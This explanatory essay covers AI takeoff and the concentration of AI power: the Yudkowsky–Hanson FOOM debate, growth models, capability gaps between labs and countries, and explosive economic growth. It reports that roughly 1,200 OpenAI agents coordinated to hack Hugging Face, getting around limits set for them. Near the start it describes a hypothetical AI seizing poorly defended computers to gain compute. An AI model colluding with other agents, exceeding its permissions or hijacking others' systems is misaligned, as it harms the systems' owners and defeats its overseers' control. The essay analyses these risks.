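Yudkowsky also explained how one system could get far ahead. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make its planned improvements, but that gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if this made the AI only ten times as fast, the 50 years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would run on all the new hardware. AI agents can now carry out some such intrusions. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, although the agents obtained private information rather than a vast supply of computing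 power.

Yudkowsky doubted that many smaller minds could make up for such a lead by working together. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimp's, but four chimps can't do a human's work. He also noted that AI programs at the time shared very little of what they had learned.

Hanson thought this ignored how much every innovator depends on others. In *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, he wrote that advances in each part of the world rely on advances everywhere else. To take over, a small group would need a technology that it could keep improving alone and that was enough to win. He wrote that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but that groups that traded were too, and remained far ahead. One reader replied that a company like Google doesn't have to isolate itself, because it can use everyone else's ideas while keeping its own tools secret, though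 it would give up the money it could have made by selling them.

Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, they should coincide with the largest increases in growth. Hanson found that perhaps two of five major events in the early fossil record fit. The arrival of humans, farming and industry also seemed to have raised growth by similar amounts, although Yudkowsky's theory appeared to make the arrival of humans much more important than the other two. Yudkowsky answered that better design doesn't always produce growth. Wolves that hunt 20% better but need 10% more energy could end up with a smaller population, because prey is limited.

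Hanson reasonably asked how anyone could trust a theory that is so hard to connect to data. But his own economic model of machine intelligence also had a serious gap, since it didn't consider minds that think faster than people. History can't settle the matter because, as Yudkowsky wrote in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, people could find a precedent for either outcome afterwards, comparing a local takeoff to the origin of life or a global one to the invention of agriculture.

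So far, Hanson has been closer to the truth about who makes progress. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a typical "foom" scenario as one in which a small team builds the decisive system. In practice, several large companies have improved AI over years, using one another's ideas and enormous numbers of chips. But Yudkowsky's picture of a general system looks more accurate than Hanson's view of how AI would gain its skills. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recalls his view as implying that intelligence needs custom engineering for each skill, but today's models didn't learn their skills that way.

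### Many services instead of one system

The engineer Eric Drexler described another alternative to a single self-improving AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job such as translating a text or testing a program. Some services would help develop others, so AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, even if none had broad goals.

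AI in 2026 has features of both pictures. Companies divide work among many agents with limited tasks, as Drexler suggested, but those agents often run on the same general model. His argument also leaves largely open who holds power. One company could own most of the services, which would leave control over AI highly concentrated even without a single dominant system.

### Two projects three months apart

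Suppose two projects follow the same growth law and one is always three months behind. If ability doubles every 4.5 months, the leader always has about 1.6 times the rival's ability, because 2^(3/4.5) is 1.59.

Now suppose that both follow dA/dt = cA^1.39, the law that Chan and colleagues' estimates imply for fully automated research. If the leader's ability starts at 1 and its first doubling again takes 4.5 months, its ability after t months is

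A(t) = (1 − t/19)^(−1/0.39)

which reaches infinity at 19 months. The rival reaches each level three months later, so the ratio between them is

((22 − t) / (19 − t))^2.56

| Months elapsed | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Ratio | Ratio under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 114 | 19 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
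| 18 | 1,900 | 54 | 35 | 1.6 |

The ratio rises from about 1.5 to about 35 even though the rival stays three months behind. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement therefore makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The law will fail before it reaches infinity, and probably before month 18, when the next doubling would take only a week. The lead then depends on what replaces the law. If growth stops speeding up at month 16 and becomes exponential, the ratio rises to 13 by month 19, when the rival reaches the same growth rate, and then stays at 13. If both projects hit the same ceiling, the rival catches up completely three months after the leader reaches it.

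Even a 35-fold lead might not be overwhelming. The lead is in software efficiency (A), so a rival with 35 times as many chips could run just as many AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues equate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and a 35-fold gain is only about half of that on a logarithmic scale. A lead of that size could be a large advantage in research or hacking, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to defeat a determined rival.

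### When is a lead decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for technological and other advantages great enough to allow "complete world domination". He argued that if takeoff lasts days or weeks, one project may complete its takeoff before any other project starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

The leader also needs time to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't take over the world, and Soviet spies helped end its monopoly. A three-month lead in AI software might disappear before the leader could build a new weapons factory. A lead could matter much sooner in cyberspace, where Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They add that rivals who feared this might attack first. But AI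 could strengthen defence more than attack in some areas, which would make a lead less useful.

### What closes gaps and what widens them

Rivals can copy a discovery much more easily than they can make it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that performance improved with more computation per answer, and this information alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model.

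When a company sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its outputs. Researchers who change jobs take unpublished ideas with them, and spies and hackers can steal what companies keep secret. It would be almost impossible to stop every rival from getting a new chip or robot and taking it apart.

A company can block some of this copying by using its best models only in-house. If it waits six months before selling access to a model, a rival that copies the outputs starts at least six months late. Anthropic already has unreleased models that predict text better than any it sells. But waiting reduces the revenue the company needs for chips, and competitors may win its customers.

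Full automation of research could also make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI does all the research, no human will know the important methods, so spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter also expects the leader's AI to be much better at stopping hackers and thinks it won't be hard to prevent the AIs themselves from leaking secrets. The Hugging Face incident makes the last point doubtful, because OpenAI's agents got around limits the company had set for them.

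Computing power can widen a lead as well. A company with better models can attract more investment, and its better algorithms let it get more out of each chip, so it can afford to outbid rivals. This is a bigger threat when chips are scarce, because each chip the leader buys is one a rival can't have.

Governments could make it less likely that one project dominates by breaking up a leading company or forcing it to share its technology. They could also make it more likely by protecting the company's monopoly, merging several projects into one or keeping chips from foreign rivals.

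The outcome depends on whether copying speeds up along with AI progress. If the rival in the example were one month behind instead of three, the ratio at month 18 would be 5.9 instead of 35. Leaks and copying could therefore prevent most of the gap, but only if they still worked when a month's delay meant missing several doublings. Whether they would can't be determined by measuring today's gaps between developers.

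### One system, one company or one country

Yudkowsky worried about domination by an AI system, which could happen even if its developers wanted to prevent it. A company or country could dominate through AI only if people kept control of the systems. One company's success doesn't necessarily put a single AI in charge, since copies of the same model can have different instructions and customers.

#### A company

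Forethought considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could produce more than the rest of the world combined. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps because it was the first to automate AI research. It would also need a great deal of physical capital, such as factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, far too much for the company to buy.

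The company would therefore have to build equipment that makes more equipment. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought estimates a much slower rate of one doubling a year for the period just after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. Forethought later added that the company would probably have much better AI by this stage, which makes faster doubling more likely. Even so, a government would have strong reasons to step in long before a private company gained so much industrial power.

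#### A country

A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without conquering anyone, by outgrowing everyone else. If AI and robots do most of the work, more output pays for more AI and robots, which produce more output. If this feedback is strong enough, larger economies grow faster, though most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth greatly. In Forethought's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another, and its output in the model reaches infinity after 30 years. Its output will be three times the other's after 15 years and 11 times after 27.

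Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country would probably need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

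Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. In one of Forethought's examples, suddenly ending trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also avoid the drop by reducing trade gradually.

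Copying is the more serious obstacle to one project's dominance. Forethought expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. German workers might use instructions from an American AI to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build more there. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer.

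Forethought thinks a government might do that if a small group had seized power, or if a group of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals. The United States has already restricted exports of AI chips. But members of such an alliance might worry about being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding agreement might hold the alliance together.

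A country that outgrew the rest might still lose its lead once its technology reached physical limits and others caught up. It could prevent that by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so the potential gains are enormous. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's energy and keep that share permanently. Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses, which makes this path look easier than it would be, because rivals who expected to lose power permanently would have strong reason to act while they still could.

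## How concentrated is AI progress today?

In 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about three months apart in ability, and the best open and Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the leader. Spending on computing power is more concentrated than ability. AI companies also have stronger in-house models that outsiders can't test.

### The leading American companies

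The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to estimate these gaps in months. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so one point is a little less than a month of progress. The table applies that rate to scores Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Company | Best score, end of 2025 | Best score, May 2026 | Months behind OpenAI, May 2026 |
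|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 154.2 | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | 153.5 | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 149.9 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | not given | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | 145.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | 145.8 | 150.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai (China) | 144.6 | 149.9 | 8.1 |

The gap among American companies has narrowed a lot since 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, and in Epoch AI's data no other company's model matched its score until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later.

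The exact order of the top three means little because it changes with the version of the index. An earlier version put Google's Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the May version puts GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. The leader also changes often. By mid-November, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was scoring a little below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

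### Open and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, but can use a closed model only through its developer or a partner. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

To get this figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if an open model must score higher outright. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

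The lag may be longer than six or seven months, because open models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks.

By Epoch AI's measure, the lag has grown slightly. Its earlier analysis found an average lag of three months and seven points between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag varied widely over that period, which is easier to see in the comparison between countries.

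### The United States and China

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones, according to Epoch AI, and every model at the frontier was American. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so this gap is largely the same as the one between open and closed models.

The gap between US and Chinese models reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. It fell to about four months in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which outscored the o1-preview model OpenAI had released the previous September. The gap had widened again by the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

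Estimates of how far DeepSeek lagged American models in 2026 depend heavily on who chose the tests. In DeepSeek's published benchmark results, its April model, V4 Pro, was about level with American models that were two months old. The company's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found a lag of eight months (CAISI (2026)).

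In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of competition maths problems, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100%, but it was far behind on a private test of translating software into other programming languages, scoring 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

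CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's own, even though CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them were not public.

The gap may have been smaller by June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released that month, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and calculated that GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, when the best closed model already scored 60.

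Estimates of how far Chinese models trail US ones differ partly because of rounding. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a trailing model rarely has the same score as an earlier leader. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, so its lag could reasonably be given as either eight months or five. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the two trends.

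Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts it at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) says the index uses Arena scores, which come from people voting on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. Voters may barely notice a difference that matters a lot in a day-long programming task, and a percentage doesn't show how long catching up would take.

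The gap between the countries is therefore smaller than in early 2024, but probably no smaller than in January 2025. It could grow again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that export controls on chips and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on another model's outputs) might widen the gap to nine months. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that American companies' use of AI in their own research may also be widening it.

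China has more companies near the front than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese developers. If one Chinese developer stalls, another can take its place, so China's position depends less on any single company.

### Who pays for the computing power

A few American companies pay for much of the world's new AI hardware. According to Fortune, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Amazon accounts for about 30% of the total, so no single company dominates the group. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

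Spending is only a rough guide to who controls computing power. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, and two of the three leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing power from larger companies that also compete with them.

The difference between countries is much larger. The Next Web reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. These figures exclude government money, so they probably make China look further behind than it is.

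So far, this advantage has produced a lead of only months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. xAI used perhaps 86 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. The estimates for the American models are speculative, but the errors would have to be very large to eliminate the difference in compute.

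General progress in algorithms can't explain it, because at a threefold improvement a year, six months would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7. Moonshot may have had unusually efficient methods, or it may have saved compute by learning from models others had built. Copying would help China less if it tried to take the lead, so its shortage of chips would matter more. Computing power will also matter more as AI does more of the research.

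### Unreleased models

All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Chan and colleagues note that developers use new systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 give a rough estimate of how far each company's best unreleased model was ahead of its best released one. At Anthropic's recent rate of improvement, its unreleased model was three to four months of progress ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. The same calculation puts OpenAI's unreleased model about two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

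These figures cover only pretraining, and a model needs further training and safety tests before release. A gap of two to four months may therefore be an ordinary production delay rather than companies holding back finished models. It also doesn't mean that the top companies are further apart than they look, because they all have unreleased models.

The public may also get a restricted version of a model after its release. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with the strongest American models, it used versions of the American models that ordinary customers can't get, with some safeguards switched off so that they wouldn't refuse hacking tasks.

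Loss curves don't show how useful the internal models are for research either. Anthropic says public benchmarks can't show this and that it takes direct evidence from inside AI companies, but that evidence can be limited. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had to judge in February 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its junior researchers. Most of the relevant tests were already too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

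### How quickly methods spread

Reasoning models are a good case to trace because OpenAI's o1-preview has a clear release date and rivals soon built similar systems. The dates and ECI scores in the table come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Release | Weeks after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 0 | 135.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (open) | Alibaba | November 28, 2024 | 11 | not given |
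| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 19 | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 24 | 141.6 |

OpenAI kept the details of its o1 reasoning models secret, but this gave it a lead of only a few months. Alibaba had an open reasoning model within three months of o1-preview's release. DeepSeek's R1 did better than o1-preview and came within three points of the full o1, which OpenAI had released the month before. Anthropic, which had far more money than DeepSeek, released its first reasoning model five weeks after R1.

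Hacking ability seems to have spread less evenly. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their choice, the most serious kind of attack, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

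The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trained a model on Claude's answers would get few examples of advanced hacking. The model could then match Claude on ordinary benchmarks and still be much worse at hacking.

This is plausible, but other evidence doesn't fit it well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, compared with six months overall. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind on such tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, about the same as the lag on stricter measures of general ability. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities have spread, and Kimi K3's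 results are a good example.

These measurements cover a period when people still directed most AI research, so they don't show that the gaps would stay small if AI took over that work. If progress sped up tenfold, as in Chan and colleagues' example, a rival four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at today's pace.

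## How could AI make the world economy grow many times faster?

The number of workers limits how fast an economy can grow, because companies can buy more machines but can't make more people. If AI could do people's work, investment could expand the workforce too. In standard growth models, output could then grow by 30% a year or more if AI workers were cheap enough. Growth could also keep speeding up, because a larger economy can pay for more research.

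### Growth with a fixed workforce

Economists often describe an economy's yearly output Y with the formula

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. With 1% more labour, output rises by 0.7%, and with 1% more capital it rises by 0.3%. Doubling both doubles output.

An economy that adds only capital soon stops growing. Giving the same workers twice as many machines raises output by just 23%, but twice as many machines wear out each year. Eventually the country's savings are only enough to replace what wears out, and output per worker can then rise only through better technology. If technology improves by 1.4% a year, output per worker grows by 2%, because some of the extra output is invested in more capital, which raises output further.

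US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Labour's share of income has also been fairly stable. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI ends one or both of these patterns.

### When companies can build workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, keep the same formula but let L include digital workers, AI systems that each do the work of one person. Growth is fastest in the long run if 70% of investment goes to digital workers and 30% to other capital. The growth rate is then

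growth = saving rate × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

where capital includes the digital workers. Output per dollar no longer falls as capital builds up, because the workforce grows as fast as the machines. The economy can therefore keep growing even if technology stands still.

Using US output, employment and capital in 2019, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate yearly output per dollar of capital as 1,262 divided by (cost of a digital worker in dollars)^0.7. They estimate that cost at $15,000, the price at the time of enough chips to match a human brain, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Each dollar of capital would then produce $1.51 a year, compared with about $0.29 in the actual US economy. If people saved 20% of output, the economy would grow by 30% a year.

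That figure leaves out depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their cost estimate that chips last three years, so about a third of the digital workforce would wear out each year. If other capital loses 5% of its value a year, average depreciation is about 25%, and growth falls from 30% to 5%.

| Cost of a digital worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth with 20% saved, no depreciation | Growth with 20% saved, 25% depreciation | Growth with 40% saved, 25% depreciation |
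|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6% | none | none |
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| $7,500 | $2.45 | 49% | 24% | 73% |
| $1,500 | $7.55 | 151% | 126% | 277% |

These are continuous rates, so at 126% output doubles in less than seven months. The $150,000 row applies if matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, which is near the high end of the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu cite. In that case, investment couldn't replace chips as fast as they wear out, so people would keep doing most of the work. A saving rate of 40% is high, but some East Asian countries have reached it.

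Halving the cost from $15,000 raises growth from 5% to 24%, so the case for explosive growth depends heavily on cheap AI. Erdil and Besiroglu note that chip prices had been halving about every two and a half years, and better software could reduce the cost further. But a rush to build digital workers could push chip prices up.

Physical work would need robots as well. An industrial robot for spot welding costs about $100,000, although mass production could make it much cheaper. If every digital worker needed a robot at that price, growth with a 20% savings rate would be only about 7%, even with no depreciation. Turning savings into working factories also takes time, and an average delay of about three years would cut the 30% figure to 19%.

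Demand could also limit growth, because the number of consumers wouldn't grow with the number of AI workers. All the extra output would have to raise consumption per person, and people might not value much more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this would make explosive growth considerably harder if AI couldn't speed up research, but argue that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would raise output enormously without any new technology.

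Very fast growth could also be temporary. Suppose AI supplies almost unlimited labour for 90% of tasks, people still have to do the other 10%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. With everyone free to work on that 10%, output eventually rises 100-fold. If that took 17 years, growth would average about 30% a year and then fall. But if AI raised the labour and machinery available for each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold.

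### More output pays for more research

The explanation so far leaves out improvements in technology. An economy with twice the output can also spend twice as much on research, and better technology makes every digital worker and machine more productive.

Ideas get harder to find, so the returns to this research are modest. For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of about 0.32, which means doubling research effort eventually makes technology 25% better. Research alone could not sustain an acceleration with an r so far below 1, but here it doesn't have to, because digital workers and machines also multiply as output grows.

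Growth accelerates if r plus the returns to labour and capital is above 1. If doubling both labour and capital doubles output, their combined returns are 1 and the total is 1.32. Growth could still accelerate even if doubling them raised output by only 65%.

For example, in the $15,000 case with 20% saved and 25% depreciation, output doubles about every 14 years if technology never improves. If research instead gets a constant share of output and its results arrive immediately, then by the time output has doubled, technology is 25% better and each dollar of capital produces $1.88 instead of $1.51.

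| Doubling of output | Years taken with fixed technology | Years taken with growing research |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14 | 5.8 |
| 2nd | 14 | 2.8 |
| 3rd | 14 | 1.7 |
| 4th | 14 | 1.2 |

When research grows, growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years. Real growth would be slower because research results take time to arrive and spread, and physical limits would stop it long before infinity.

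### Did population growth once work this way?

The same kind of feedback may have operated for most of history, with people having more children rather than building more digital workers. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) argues that more people meant more inventors, whose inventions let the land feed more people. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and that population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, so its growth is hyperbolic.

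The table gives some of Kremer's data.

| Year | World population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% |
| AD 600 | 200 | 0.05% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

From one million BC to 1990, world population grew about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. Kremer recounts that in 1960 three engineers extended a similar curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s.

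Kremer's fuller model explains the slowdown. As technology improved faster, population couldn't keep up, so people became richer. Above a certain income, richer families have fewer children, so higher output no longer made the number of inventors grow ever faster. This weakened the feedback, and economic growth levelled off too.

AI could restore the feedback because companies can turn output directly into digital workers. Erdil and Besiroglu use the biological limit on human population growth to explain why long-run economic growth has rarely gone much above 3% a year. The number of digital workers could grow far faster than the human population.

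Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same history as a series of jumps instead of a smooth acceleration. It fits three periods of roughly steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output. Output grew around a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. If a new period were again a hundred times faster than today's 3% a year, output would double about every 12 weeks. This extrapolates from only two transitions, which is a very weak basis for a forecast.

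#### Problems with the historical argument

The early figures are highly uncertain. Kremer's population estimates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and most of his figures before 1900 come from one 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. He points out that random errors would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow faster than they did.

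Other data sets don't provide much independent confirmation. Angus Maddison's estimates for the period before 1500 also draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). DeLong's well-known series for world output, in *Estimating World GDP* (1998), takes its population figures from Kremer. One version also infers early income per person from population growth, so a graph of it can't independently show that faster population growth went with rising output.

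Kremer's own figures also fit his model poorly between 4000 BC and AD 600. Population rose almost 30-fold over that period, so its growth rate should have risen about 30-fold as well, but the rate was slightly lower at the end than at the start. Much of the evidence for the pattern therefore comes from the past thousand years, and a single large change around the Industrial Revolution might explain much of that evidence.

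Even a good fit wouldn't prove that larger populations caused faster progress. Kremer tests one alternative explanation, that technology speeds up its own growth regardless of population. To match the early data, each doubling of technology would have to make it grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened after the Second World War. He also finds that among societies isolated from one another, those with larger initial populations progressed faster. This is better evidence than the world totals, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Some economists think institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of people.

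The historical argument therefore only mildly supports explosive growth. It suggests that growth doesn't have to stay at 2% or 3% a year, but the calculation with digital workers doesn't depend on this argument.

### How much has to be automated?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones work out which kinds of automation would produce explosive growth. They distinguish between growth that speeds up without limit but is always finite and growth that becomes infinite on a particular date.

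The first kind can occur if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving for other reasons. In the example with $15,000 digital workers, suppose technology improves by 2% a year. Output initially grows by about 7% a year, with 5 points from investment and 2 from technology. After ten years, each dollar of capital is 22% more productive, and output grows by about 14% a year.

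The second kind can occur if machines do all the research, even if people still make all the goods. Better technology raises output, some of which is invested in more research machines, and those machines improve technology further. In Aghion and colleagues' example, output becomes infinite in finite time as long as existing ideas make new research somewhat more productive.

Automation doesn't have to be complete if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. The condition then depends on four numbers:

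- a is the share of goods production that machines do.
- b is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%.
- c is the share of research that machines do.
- d is the percentage by which the output of research rises when existing technology improves by 1%.

Growth is explosive if

b/(1−a) × c/(1−d) > 1

The first factor measures how strongly better technology increases capital, and the second measures how strongly more capital improves technology. If a, c and d are all 0.5 and b is 1, the product is 2, so automating half of each kind of work is more than enough to meet the condition. The economist Phil Trammell found and corrected an error in the original proof, but the condition stayed the same. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) includes a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which uses the term "loop gain" for the product.

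The requirement is much higher with a more realistic value of r for research as a whole, 0.32. If machines do the same share x of production and research, the loop gain is then 0.32x/(1−x), which passes 1 when x is about 76%. The corresponding share for production in the ordinary growth model at the start is 30%.

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, tasks that only people can do eventually limit growth, so growth can explode only if machines can do everything. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case. If it were above 1, capital could replace researchers so easily that growth should explode even without further automation, which hasn't happened.

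An elasticity below 1 can also explain why two centuries of automation haven't made growth explode. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and labour still earns about two-thirds of all income even as the share of tasks that people do approaches zero. Automated tasks become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the tasks people still do.

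Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself. If physical work remains essential, unlimited intelligence has only a modest direct effect on output. Economic growth explodes only if the AI can also find ways to make physical work far more productive.

### Linked feedback in software, hardware and the wider economy

Returns to research differ between fields, and progress in one field can help another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors together. For example, better software provides more AI researchers for chip design, and better chips let the same software do more research. Higher economic output then funds more work on both. Growth can become explosive even if no single sector could sustain an acceleration on its own.

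A two-sector example with invented numbers shows how the links work. Each entry in the table gives the change in yearly progress when one existing technology is 1% better.

| Yearly progress in | Software 1% better | Hardware 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.8% | +0.6% |
| Hardware | +0.2% | +0.7% |

If only software improves, its growth rate falls, because software that is 1% better raises yearly software progress by just 0.8%. Hardware's growth rate also falls if only hardware improves. But if software gets 2% better and hardware 1% better, yearly progress rises by 2 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2% in software and by 2 × 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.1% in hardware. Both growth rates go up, because yearly progress in each sector rises by a larger percentage than the technology itself.

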